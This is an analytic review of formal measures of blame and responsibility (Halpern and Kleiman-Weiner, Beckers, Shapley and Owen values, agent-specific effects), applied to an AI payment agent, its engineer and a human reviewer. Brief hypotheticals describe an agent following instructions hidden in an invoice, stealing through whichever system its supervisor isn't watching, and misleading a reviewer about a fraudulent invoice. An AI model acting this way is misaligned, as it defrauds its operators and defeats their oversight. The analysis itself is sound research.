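Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure how much an action raised the probability of the outcome. For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, let

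δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)).

They then allow for the cost of the alternative. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob for doing nothing. The blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N,

where c is the expected cost of an action and N is a number larger than any of these costs. The analyst chooses N, and a larger N gives costs less weight. The overall blameworthiness of a is the highest value over all the alternatives.

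Suppose the reviewer should have put the chance of fraud at 60%. Approving costs nothing. Phoning the supplier costs £20 of working time and would cut the chance of a loss to 5%. Rejecting the payment rules out a loss but costs £60 on average in late fees.

| Alternative to approving | δ | Blameworthiness with N = £100 | Blameworthiness with N = £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the supplier | 0.55 | 0.55 × 80/100 = 0.44 | 0.55 × 980/1,000 = 0.54 |
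| Reject the payment | 0.60 | 0.60 × 40/100 = 0.24 | 0.60 × 940/1,000 = 0.56 |

The reviewer's blameworthiness is 0.44 with the smaller N and 0.56 with the larger one. The choice of N also changes what counts as the reviewer's main failing, from not phoning to not rejecting. An analyst comparing the reviewer with the engineer or the AI agent should use the same N for each.

A better alternative affects a party's blameworthiness for an outcome only if it would have made that outcome less likely. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it can't save five of them, but it lowers the sixth person's chance of dying to 20%. Someone who doesn't pull the lever has blameworthiness 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling it has no downside, 0.8 for the sixth.

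The measure gives a strange result when someone is sure that an outcome will happen whatever they do. If one approval is enough and the reviewer is sure that a colleague will approve the payment, rejecting it would not lower the chance of a loss, so the reviewer's blameworthiness is 0. If the colleague is equally sure about the reviewer, the colleague's blameworthiness is also 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result for someone who votes for a candidate the army would certainly have installed anyway, though they doubt that anyone could be so certain in practice. When every member of a group can make this excuse, they suggest measuring the blameworthiness of the group as a whole.

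### Requiring both causation and foresight

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds it unacceptable that nobody is responsible in such cases. On his definition, a party is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome, by the counterfactual NESS test, and it believed that some alternative would have either

- made the outcome less likely, or
- left the outcome equally likely but made the party less likely to be a cause of it.

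The two reviewers who are sure of each other are both responsible under the second option, because each could have rejected the payment and so avoided being a cause of the loss, without making the loss more likely.

Beckers developed this definition by criticising two others. Braham and van Hees hold a party responsible if it caused the outcome and failed to minimise the probability of causing it. Beckers's counterexample is a bomb with two switches, either of which sets it off. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will turn on the first switch, and turns on the second, which raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%. If the first switch is on, the bomb explodes whatever the position of the second, but through different circuits. When the second switch is on, the explosion comes through a circuit that doesn't depend on it. When the second switch is off, its being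 off completes the circuit that sets off the bomb. Turning on the second switch therefore causes the explosion only if the first is off, which has a 40% chance, while leaving it off causes the explosion if the first is on, which has a 60% chance. Because turning it on minimises the assassin's chance of causing the explosion, Braham and van Hees's condition would not hold the assassin responsible, even though this made the explosion certain.

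Beckers assembled the other definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work, since they did not define moral responsibility themselves. It combines their notion of blameworthiness with the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of cause. Besides leaving nobody responsible when everyone is certain what everyone else will do, it can fail when one party obeys another. Beckers cites a case by Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders the members to join in shooting a victim, and any one shot would be enough to kill. Whether anyone shoots depends on the leader's decision, so the modified definition counts only the leader as a cause. Likewise, if a manager submitted a fraudulent payment and also ordered an obedient AI agent to submit it, the modified definition would count only the manager as a cause. The counterfactual NESS test counts both the manager and the agent.

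Beckers's degree of responsibility is 0 for a party that is not responsible, and otherwise

E + α × max(0, C).

Here E is how much the action raised the probability of the outcome, C is how much it raised the probability that the party would cause the outcome, and α is the weight given to C. Both increases are measured relative to the action that makes the outcome least likely. If several actions tie, the baseline is the one among them least likely to make the party a cause.

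The table compares the three measures for a reviewer who approves a payment with a 60% chance of being fraudulent, ignoring costs.

| Case | Degree of blame | Blameworthiness | Beckers's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reviewer, and the money is lost | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6α |
| A colleague is certain to approve too, and the money is lost | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6α |
| Only reviewer, and the payment turns out to be genuine | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

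The degree of blame and the degree of blameworthiness depend only on beliefs held before the action, so a careless reviewer gets the same score whether or not a loss follows. Beckers's degree also requires an actual loss. His numbers are not on the same scale as the other two, because he doesn't fix α, and with α = 1 his value in the first row is 1.2.

His measure sensibly takes into account what each party expects of the others. Suppose a careless reviewer expects a careful colleague to reject nine frauds in ten, and the colleague expects the careless reviewer to approve nine in ten. If both approve a fraud, the careless reviewer scores 0.54 + 0.6α and the colleague 0.06 + 0.6α, because the careless reviewer had more reason to think that their own approval would decide the outcome.

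Beckers says much less about control. For current AI systems, he treats any action that results from the program running correctly as under the system's control. An AI agent that follows instructions hidden in an invoice meets this condition, and so does a script that pays every invoice. The condition allows an AI system to be a responsible party, but it doesn't measure how much control the system had compared with its operators.

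### What an AI system believed

Applying any of these measures to the AI agent requires knowing what it believed, or what to use in place of a belief. Strict knowledge may not be necessary, because philosophers tend to analyse awareness and foresight as true belief, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. For an AI system, there are at least three candidates for the belief or its substitute.

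The simplest evidence of what the agent believed is what it states. Suppose that before paying, it writes in the log that the chance of fraud is 1%. This figure is easy to obtain, but the agent might have given a different one if the question had been worded differently, and the figure may not have affected the decision to pay. Developers could also lower their agents' blame by training them to express less doubt.

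A calibrated probability corrects for overconfidence. The analyst collects many invoices that the agent gave a 1% chance of fraud and counts how many were fraudulent. If 30% were, the analyst uses 30% instead. The agent didn't have this figure when it paid, but an operator who had run the same test would have known it. Poor calibration may therefore be stronger evidence of the operators' blame than of the agent's.

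The last candidate is the standard the system was built to meet. If an agent sold for checking invoices should notice a changed account number, and noticing it would have put the chance of fraud at 60%, the analyst uses 0.6. If the reviewer was sure to approve, the agent's degree of blame is 0.01, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on which candidate the analyst picks. This standard most closely matches the should-have-known test for humans, but someone has to set it, and a developer could reduce the agent's blame by promising less.

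Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only what humans could have foreseen. They assign each part of an AI system to the person or organisation that developed, deployed or maintained it. This is practical for deciding who should pay, but it gives no separate figure for the AI system.

### Errors the AI system did not flag

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, attribute responsibility using the standard an AI system should meet. They first measure the blameworthiness of the decision to introduce the system as the increase in the probability of error compared with humans working alone, discounted for any savings.

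They tried this on essays in which eighth-grade students argued whether computers benefit society. Two people had scored each essay from 1 to 6. The researchers replaced one scorer with GPT-4 and compared the new totals with the reference scores. Agreement was 0.478, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They reported a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522.

That number is hard to interpret because it measures disagreement rather than the probability of an error, and because it compares GPT-4 with perfect agreement, which a second pair of human graders would not reach either. If replacing one grader with another person had given an agreement of 0.7, the drop due to GPT-4 would have been only about 0.22. The number also applies to the decision to use GPT-4, so it does not divide responsibility between GPT-4 and the people who chose it.

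Qi, Schölkopf and Jin classify individual errors in systems where the AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. They call an error inevitable if the human working alone would also have made it, and avoidable if not. They tested this division on chest X-rays, using a weaker image classifier as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor.

| Type of error | Who is responsible | Number in the X-ray study |
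|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, flagged | The human | 2 |
| Inevitable, unflagged | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |

The verdict in the middle row is surprising, and it covers more than half of the 158 errors. Flagging these cases would have changed nothing, because the stand-in for the doctor would have made the same mistake. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin acknowledge that the verdict seems counterintuitive, but reply that a responsible AI system should always consider that asking a human might help, whether or not it would have helped in a particular case.

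The human would have corrected 73 of the 156 unflagged errors (47%), and the AI may have had no way to tell which. That is a reason to criticise how the AI handles uncertain cases in general, but it doesn't show that failing to flag a case caused an error that would have happened anyway.

Treating the AI's answer and its decision not to flag as separate variables resolves most of the difficulty. In all 83 cases, the AI's wrong answer was a but-for cause of the error, since a correct answer would have gone straight through. The AI therefore bears causal responsibility for these errors, and calling them "inevitable" is misleading. The decision not to flag only determined whether the AI or the human would make the mistake, much as choosing between two banks only determines which one makes a payment already ordered. The people who designed the flagging did not cause these 83 errors by setting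 it badly, although they may have caused them in other ways, such as by choosing a weak model.

The division also mishandles errors in which the AI misleads the human. Suppose the payment agent flags an invoice but adds that the account looks genuine, and the reviewer approves it. Without that comment, the reviewer would have rejected the invoice. The error is avoidable, so the rule assigns it to the AI and the designers of the flagging. The reason given for this rule is that flagging would have prevented the error, but here the agent did flag the invoice. The agent's comment and the reviewer's approval were both but-for causes, and the reviewer's degree of blame depends on how much they should have trusted the comment.

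## Dividing responsibility into shares that add up to one

The three parties' degrees of responsibility for the lost payment add up to 3, and degrees of blame have no fixed total either. If the company wants to recover part of the loss from the agent's developer, it needs shares that add up to one. Many researchers compute these with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them.

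### Averaging over orders

The analyst first gives every group S of parties a value v(S), which is the outcome when the members of S act as they actually did and everyone else takes their default action. In the payment example, v(S) is 1 if the company loses the money and 0 if it doesn't. The default actions are to keep the limit, propose nothing and reject the payment, so only the group of all three parties has value 1.

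The analyst then adds the parties one at a time and notes how much the value rises as each one joins. This rise is the party's marginal contribution. Three parties can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Party whose action completes the loss |
|---|---|
| Engineer, agent, reviewer | Reviewer |
| Engineer, reviewer, agent | Agent |
| Agent, engineer, reviewer | Reviewer |
| Agent, reviewer, engineer | Engineer |
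| Reviewer, engineer, agent | Agent |
| Reviewer, agent, engineer | Engineer |

Each party completes the loss in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. For n parties, the Shapley value of party i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that does not contain i. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. Ten parties can join in 3,628,800 orders but form only 1,024 groups, so the formula is much quicker than listing orders, although the number of groups still doubles with each added party.

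*MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining how teams of AI agents behave, lists the four axioms that usually justify the Shapley value:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the value of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** Parties that contribute equally get equal shares.
- **Null player.** A party that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** A party's share of two losses taken together is the sum of its shares of each.

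No other rule satisfies all four conditions. In the basic payment model, the first two are enough to determine the shares. They require dividing the whole loss and treating equal positions equally, so each of the three identically placed parties gets a third. This result follows from the choice of those conditions, and it would be the same whether the agent had planned the fraud or misread an invoice.

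The Shapley value is more informative when the parties' positions differ, because it takes account of every group in which a party makes a difference, not just the smallest. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) points out that under Chockler and Halpern's measure, a component that matters in one small group can score higher than one that matters in hundreds of slightly larger groups.

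### Setting the value of a group

The shares depend heavily on the default actions. Suppose again that a careful clerk would have proposed the fraudulent payment in 5% of cases, an earlier version of the agent in 60%, and the same agent, run again, in 90%. The value of a group is now the probability of a loss. If the clerk is the default, the engineer and the reviewer together have a value of 0.05, because their actions would have led to a loss in 5% of cases with the clerk in the agent's place.

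| Default action for the agent | AI agent | Engineer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes nothing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Acts as a careful clerk would | 31.7% | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| Acts as the earlier version would | 13.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Runs again unchanged | 3.3% | 48.3% | 48.3% |

A Shapley share depends on the baseline used to calculate it, so anyone who reports the share should also report the baseline. "MACIE" uses a baseline policy for the agents outside the group, and *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures risk relative to a safe baseline. A developer who could choose the baseline could reduce the agent's share to almost nothing.

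An analyst could also value a group by what it could have prevented. The group's value is 1 if the company would have kept its money had the group's members taken their default actions while everyone else acted as they actually did. Any one of the three parties could have prevented the loss, so the first to join contributes 1 and the others add nothing. Each party comes first in two of the six orders, so each again gets 1/3.

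The two approaches agree whenever the defaults are the same, because a party's contribution to preventing the loss in one order equals its contribution to causing the loss in the reverse order, and the average covers every order. They can differ in models where parties choose among several alternatives and react to one another. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann note in *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) that in their models of software, the power to reach a bad state and the power to avoid it are divided the same way over all possible runs, but not for a single run that went wrong.

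### Groups that could have coordinated

Two reviewers who are each sure that the other will approve a payment both have a blameworthiness of 0. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) addresses this problem with a story about 100 fishermen. If ten or more overfish, all the fish in the lake die. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each has blameworthiness near 0, even though together they could have saved the fish.

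Their solution is to measure the blameworthiness of groups first. A group's blameworthiness is the amount by which it could have lowered the probability of the outcome by coordinating, reduced to allow for the burden of coordinating. As with individuals, the analyst takes the highest value over all the alternatives. The result is near 0 for fishermen who share no language and high for those who could easily have agreed on fines. The Shapley value then divides the total among the members.

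Suppose each of the two reviewers should have seen a 60% chance of fraud. Neither could have stopped the payment alone, but together they could have stopped it at no cost. Their group blameworthiness is therefore 0.6, and each gets 0.3. If conferring would have cost £20 of working time and N is £100, the group's blameworthiness falls to 0.6 × 80/100 = 0.48, and each reviewer gets 0.24.

Friedenberg and Halpern also give the example of a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill everyone wants. The bill needs four yes votes, but five members vote no. The first member thought that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that members could raise everyone's chances by applying pressure. Changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units.

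| Member's beliefs and vote | Blameworthiness of the committee | Blameworthiness of the member |
|---|---|---|
| As above, votes no | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her own vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure works less well | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Others have only a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| As in the first row, but votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The committee is less blameworthy in the third row than in the first, but the member is slightly more blameworthy, because her own vote matters more when pressure on others is weak. The member who votes yes is still somewhat blameworthy, since she could have put pressure on her colleagues.

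These individual figures come from different sets of beliefs, so they don't add up to any one total. To divide a loss between an AI agent and its operators, the analyst has to apply one set of beliefs and costs to everyone, such as the beliefs a reasonable party should have held. Dividing each resulting figure by the group's total then gives shares that add up to one.

### Groups in one play of a game

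Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, treat an incident as one play of a game in which the parties move in turn and may not see one another's moves. They define two ways for a group to be responsible for a loss:

- It is causally responsible if it could have avoided the loss by following a different strategy, given the strategies everyone else was following.
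- It is strategically responsible if, at some point in the play, it could have guaranteed avoiding the loss with the information it had, whatever the others did.

In both cases, a group is responsible only if no smaller part of it meets the condition. Any group that contains a responsible group gets the value 1, and the Shapley value gives each party's share.

In the firing squad with one live bullet, the causal shares match Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, and the strategic shares match their degrees of blame. The ten marksmen have equal strategic shares because no smaller group of them could have been certain of sparing the prisoner.

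Causal responsibility holds the other parties' strategies fixed but lets their actions change, so it accounts for how parties react to one another. When an AI agent steals through whichever payment system its supervisor is not watching, the supervisor's share is 0 and the agent's is 1. In another example, four bystanders reach three injured people one after another, and each bystander can help one person. Only the first helps, and someone dies. If nothing would have persuaded the other three to help, each of those three gets 1/3. If the third's help would have led the fourth to help too, the third gets 2/3, and the second and fourth get 1/6 each.

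Strategic responsibility doesn't fully measure what people could reasonably have done, because it ignores the cost of guaranteeing an outcome. A reviewer who cannot tell real invoices from fakes could have guaranteed that no fraud got through by rejecting every payment, so their strategic share is the same as if they'd had a perfect fraud detector. Friedenberg and Halpern's discount for costs would distinguish these two cases.

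### Groups whose actions have uncertain results

Mu and Najib extend the approach to systems that involve chance in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. They define a group's value as the probability of the outcome when its members act as they did and everyone else does their best to prevent that outcome. In their example, two self-driving vehicles meet at a snowy junction and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6.

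The same numbers describe an AI agent that catches 80% of frauds when it checks and a reviewer who catches 40%, if neither checks and the company pays a fraudster. The group values are 1 for both together, 0.6 for the agent alone, 0.2 for the reviewer alone, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for nobody. The Shapley values are

- agent: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64;
- reviewer: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

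The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the chance that the fraud would have got past both checks. Leaving that part unassigned seems right, since nobody could have done anything about it. Rescaling the shares to add up to one gives the agent 73% and the reviewer 27%.

The agent gets a larger share because it was better at catching fraud. If it had been only as good as the reviewer, its share would have been 50%. This split reasonably reflects who could have prevented the loss, but a developer who had to pay in proportion to the agent's share would have a reason to sell a weaker fraud detector.

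Mu and Najib also show that an agent's responsibility for "either of two outcomes" is not always the sum of its responsibility for each. An agent that only picks the bank for a payment already ordered can be fully responsible for the use of that bank but not at all for the payment. Most people would give this answer, and it requires no special choice of variables.

### The agent's share can change when its conduct does not

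Because the shares must add up to one, anything that changes another party's share can change the agent's. In every row below, the agent proposes the same payment to the same fraudster.

| Change to the model | Engineer | AI agent | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A second reviewer must also approve | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 each |
| Either of two reviewers can approve, and both do | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 each |
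| The agent counts as a planner and an executor | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The engineer and the reviewer count as one company | 1/2 together with the reviewer | 1/2 | See engineer |

The four parties in the third row can join in 24 orders. The first reviewer completes the loss only when the engineer and the agent have already joined and the second reviewer has not. This happens in two orders, so the first reviewer's share is 2/24 = 1/12. The second reviewer also gets 1/12, and the engineer and the agent split the remaining 10/12.

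The second and third rows describe real differences in how the company approves payments, so some change in the shares is reasonable. But the direction of the change is troubling, because a company that cared only about its share after a loss would choose the laxer system. The humans' combined share is 2/3 in the basic model. If the company requires a second approval and both reviewers make a mistake, the humans' share rises to 3/4. If either of two reviewers can approve a payment alone, it falls to 7/12, and with ten such reviewers it falls to about 51%.

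A backup for the agent has the opposite effect. Suppose a script would have paid the fraudster if the agent hadn't, and the employee who installed it is also a party. The agent and the installer then get 1/12 each, and the engineer and the reviewer get 5/12 each. If the analyst leaves the script in the context, the agent gets nothing. Baier, Funke and Majumdar accept equal shares for Suzy and Billy in the rock-throwing example, comparing them to two assassins who shoot the same victim. We would condemn both assassins whichever bullet arrived first. That argument relies on the assassins' shared intention to kill, so it is less convincing for an agent that sent the money and an employee whose script never ran.

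The last two rows of the table describe the same incident and differ only in how the analyst counts the parties. The analyst has a lot of freedom in this. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, for example, group the states of a program into actors by module, by the values of variables or by type of action, depending on what they want to learn. The 2026 work on extreme events goes further and treats each agent's action at each step as a separate player. In such a model, an agent whose log records more necessary steps gets a larger total share.

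Merging parties can lower or raise their combined share. The engineer and the reviewer's combined share falls from 2/3 to 1/2 when they count as one company. But when either of two reviewers can approve, their combined share rises from 1/6 to 1/3 if they count as one team. A party could therefore gain from arguing for either a split or a merger, depending on the approval rules.

### Two repairs

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, requires the analyst to group the parties into blocs first. It averages only over orders in which the members of each bloc join one after another. If the agent's planner and executor form a bloc, 12 of the 24 orders remain. The bloc completes the loss in a third of them, so the agent's share returns to 1/3, with 1/6 for each part.

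This repair makes the division less fair across individual actions, because the planner gets 1/6 and the reviewer 1/3 even though all four actions were equally necessary. It also replaces the dispute about parties with one about blocs. If the engineer and the reviewer form a bloc too, the agent's share is 1/2.

The Banzhaf index gives every group equal weight. It is the proportion of groups of other parties to which a party makes a difference, or

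β_i = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

In the basic model, the other two parties can form four groups (counting the empty one), and the agent changes the outcome by joining only one of them, so its index is 1/4. If the analyst splits the agent in two, each part has an index of 1/8, and the total is still 1/4. Splitting therefore gives no advantage, but it lowers the engineer's index from 1/4 to 1/8. The indices also don't add up to one, and rescaling them so that they do brings back the original problem.

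| Model | Shapley | Owen, agent as a bloc | Owen, agent and company as blocs | Banzhaf | Banzhaf, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Second reviewer must also approve | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Either of two reviewers can approve | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Agent counts as planner and executor | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Engineer and reviewer count as one company | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

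Only the Owen value with two blocs gives the agent the same share in every row. It is the best choice for a dispute between a company and a developer, provided they agree on the blocs before they know the results. But the share is stable because the calculation leaves out most of what happened. It gives each side 1/2 whenever both were necessary, even if the company's staff ignored ten warnings.

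### Lowering one's share by performing worse

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, add the requirement that a party should never get more blame for acting in a way that leads to a better result, if everyone else acts the same. This requirement matters if shares carry penalties, but they prove that no rule can meet it together with efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom.

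The proof uses a two-player game, which can be illustrated by a fraudulent payment of £2,000. In one version, the agent submits the whole payment for review and the reviewer approves it. In the other, the agent cancels £900 and sends the remaining £1,100 without review. The agent could also have refused to pay anything.

| What the agent does | Loss | Agent alone could have saved | Reviewer alone could have saved | Agent's Shapley value |
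|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submits everything for review | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 | £1,000 |
| Cancels £900, sends the rest unreviewed | £1,100 | £1,100 | £0 | £1,100 |

The company loses £900 less in the second version, but the agent's blame rises by £100. This result is sensible as a description of control, because an agent that bypasses the reviewer is the only party that could have stopped the payment. But if the blame is used as a penalty, an agent can reduce it by switching to the first version, which involves someone else in a larger loss.

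The same thing happened in a simulation where one agent moved through a grid and a second, much like a supervisor, could override it but was penalized for doing so. The second agent relied on a prediction of how the first would behave. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, it could receive less blame when that prediction was wrong than when it was correct, so a supervisor judged by these measures could reduce its blame by misunderstanding the system it supervises.

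Triantafyllou and colleagues propose an alternative, "average participation". For each group, it divides the amount the group could have saved equally among the members who could make a difference to at least one group. It then averages each party's share over all non-empty groups. In the example above, the agent's blame is £1,000 in the first version and (£1,100 + £0 + £1,100)/3 = £733 in the second, so the better result now brings less blame. The other £367 of the loss is assigned to nobody.

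This protection is guaranteed only while the set of parties who could have made a difference stays the same. Here the reviewer drops out of that set, and if the agent had cancelled only £100, its blame would have risen to £1,267. The measure also assigns little of the loss when parties had to act together. If only two reviewers acting together could have stopped a payment, each gets 1/6 of the loss and the other two-thirds goes unassigned. The Banzhaf index can assign more blame than the total loss. If a payment needs two of three approvals and gets all three, each approver has an index of 1/2, so a £2,000 loss produces £3,000 of blame.

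Their last concern is that a party may get more blame merely because the analyst is unsure how people behaved. In their experiments, this typically happened when the analyst worked from a single best estimate. The safe method is to give each party the lowest share consistent with the evidence. Suppose the analyst knows only that a reasonable replacement for the agent would have proposed the fraudulent payment in between 5% and 60% of cases. The lowest shares are then 13.3% for the agent and 34.2% each for the engineer and the reviewer, which leaves 18.3% unassigned. If the shares had to add up to one, the analyst would have to assign that 18.3% without evidence.

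### Contribution and fault

The Shapley value assigns the most responsibility to the party that contributes most, who may not be the party that did wrong, and a critic could object to this. Friedenberg and Halpern justify using the Shapley value with an axiom called strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, a party that adds at least as much to every group's blameworthiness in one case as in another must get at least as large a share in the first case. In 1985 Peyton Young proved that only the Shapley value satisfies this axiom together with efficiency and symmetry.

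"Contribution" here means the difference a party made to the loss compared with its default action. Handling 99% of a company's invoices therefore doesn't increase an AI agent's share of responsibility for one bad payment. The objection is stronger when a party could have prevented harm only by doing something nobody should expect of it. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a crash between two drivers. The first obeyed the law but would probably have avoided the crash by breaking the speed limit. The second ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by acting differently. A measure based on outcomes alone assigns more blame to the first driver.

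An analyst can prevent this by allowing only lawful and reasonable actions as alternatives. The first driver then gets no responsibility, but neither does the second, because no permitted action would have prevented the crash. Finding the second driver at fault requires judging their conduct against a rule of the road, which the Shapley value does not do.

Others doubt that there is always a total to divide. In 1968 the philosopher David Cooper compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient has a definite share of it. Friedenberg and Halpern take this as a rejection of the efficiency axiom. The comparison, like Sartorio's argument against degrees of causation, is most convincing when every action was necessary, as in the basic payment.

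Courts sometimes have to divide a loss even if it has no natural parts. A defendant who had to pay for the whole loss may seek repayment from the others, which requires determining each defendant's share. Friedenberg and Halpern report that in 2016 Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to cases in which the damage each person does depends on what others did before them, and found that its results seemed to agree well with some earlier court decisions.

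## Separating influence an AI adds from influence it passes on

In the basic payment model, the engineer, the AI agent and the reviewer each decide independently, but in practice operators often act through the AI system. A system prompt takes effect only when an agent follows it, and an agent's advice only when somebody acts on it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain from the developer who trained the model, through the operator who configured it and the user who gave it a task, to the agent, its tools and the harmful action. No single link is obviously responsible, and attackers can design their attacks to spread responsibility as widely as possible.

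Suppose the operator can tell the agent to pay only known accounts (P = 0) or to pay whatever account the invoice names (P = 1). The operator chooses P = 1, the agent does exactly what the prompt determines, and the money goes to a fraudster:

A = P, O = A.

The prompt and the payment are both but-for causes, so the operator and the agent each have a degree of responsibility of 1, even though the agent added nothing to the operator's decision. Shapley values don't resolve this, because they depend on what the analyst assumes about the agent.

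| Agent's default action | What "acting as it did" means for the agent | Operator's share | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays nobody | Making this payment, whatever the prompt | 0 | 1 |
| Pays nobody | Following whatever prompt it has | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Follows the prompt, as any replacement would | Following whatever prompt it has | 1 | 0 |

To choose between these rows, the analyst needs to know how much of the agent's behaviour came from the operator.

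### Effects that run through one party's later choices

The same difficulty arises when an AI system acts through people. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. The AI recommends treatment C and the patient dies. The patient would have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. This may be because E is the better treatment, or because the clinician would have rejected E and chosen something else that worked.

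An agent-specific effect measures how much of an action's effect runs through the later choices of one party, or of a chosen group. The analyst compares three scenarios:

1. The actual run, with everyone's actions as they were.
2. A run with the alternative action, in which everyone responds as they naturally would.
3. A run with the original action restored, in which the chosen party repeats its later actions from scenario 2 and everyone else repeats theirs from scenario 1.

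The effect is the difference in outcome between scenarios 3 and 1. Suppose the payment agent marks a fraudulent invoice as "verified" and the reviewer approves it. The table compares two things the agent could have done instead, either of which would have saved the money.

| Alternative action for the agent | Reviewer's response | Outcome with the agent's original action and that response | Effect that runs through the reviewer |
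|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the invoice "unverified" | Rejects it | Money kept | All of it |
| Proposes paying the supplier's real account | Approves it | Money lost | None |

The label affected the outcome only because the reviewer relied on it. Paying the right account would have saved the money even if the reviewer had behaved the same way.

An older measure, the path-specific effect, lets an action's influence travel along some links of the causal model and blocks it along others. It compares only two scenarios, which can give misleading results when parties act repeatedly. For example, a clinician might ignore the AI's recommendations and take over whenever the patient is in critical condition. A different first treatment might have changed the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's next decision. If the analyst blocks the link from the treatment to the patient's condition,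 the condition stays the same and the effect through the clinician is always 0. If the analyst leaves that link open, the measure also includes the treatment's direct effect on the patient, so a clinician who never overrides the AI can receive a positive score. Agent-specific effects avoid both problems by keeping the original treatment in scenario 3 but using the clinician's responses from scenario 2.

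Triantafyllou and colleagues tested both measures in a sepsis simulator. They trained the AI on a slightly inaccurate model of the illness, which made antibiotics too effective and drugs that raise blood pressure not effective enough, so the clinician had reasons to override it. From treatments that failed, they collected 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points.

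The effect of the AI's actions through the clinician fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached 0 when the clinician always accepted the recommendation. The path-specific measure was still positive for such a clinician. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician. The pattern held under five other versions of the noise monotonicity assumption, but in a separate simulation with known answers, using the wrong version produced large errors.

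A reviewer who approves everything would likewise have an effect of 0. A company checking its oversight can use that result to see that the reviewer isn't acting as a safeguard. But the result hardly excuses the reviewer, whose job was to check and whose approval was still a but-for cause of the loss.

### Splitting the effect in the sepsis case

In their work on decomposing effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues use the three scenarios to divide up the effect of a single decision. Their example is the failed sepsis treatment described earlier, in which the clinician could have overridden the AI at step 10. Write

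- Y₀ for the actual chance of success, which is 0 because the treatment failed;
- Y₁ for the chance of success with the override, which is 0.82;
- Yₘ for the chance of success if the step-10 treatment had stayed as it was, but the clinician and the AI had later acted as they would have after the override.

Then

Y₁ − Y₀ = (Yₘ − Y₀) + (Y₁ − Yₘ).

The first bracket is the effect through later choices, and the second is the effect through the patient's condition. They make up 45.6% and 54.4% of the total, so Yₘ is about 0.37. The Shapley value then divides the first effect between the AI and the clinician.

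| Route of the effect | Part of the total | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's later recommendations | 26.5% | 21.7 |
| The clinician's later decisions | 19.1% | 15.7 |
| The patient's condition | 54.4% | 44.6 |

Measuring the AI's and the clinician's effects separately would not have been enough, because each party's response could depend on the other's. Across 8,728 alternative actions in the simulator, the sum of these effects differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%.

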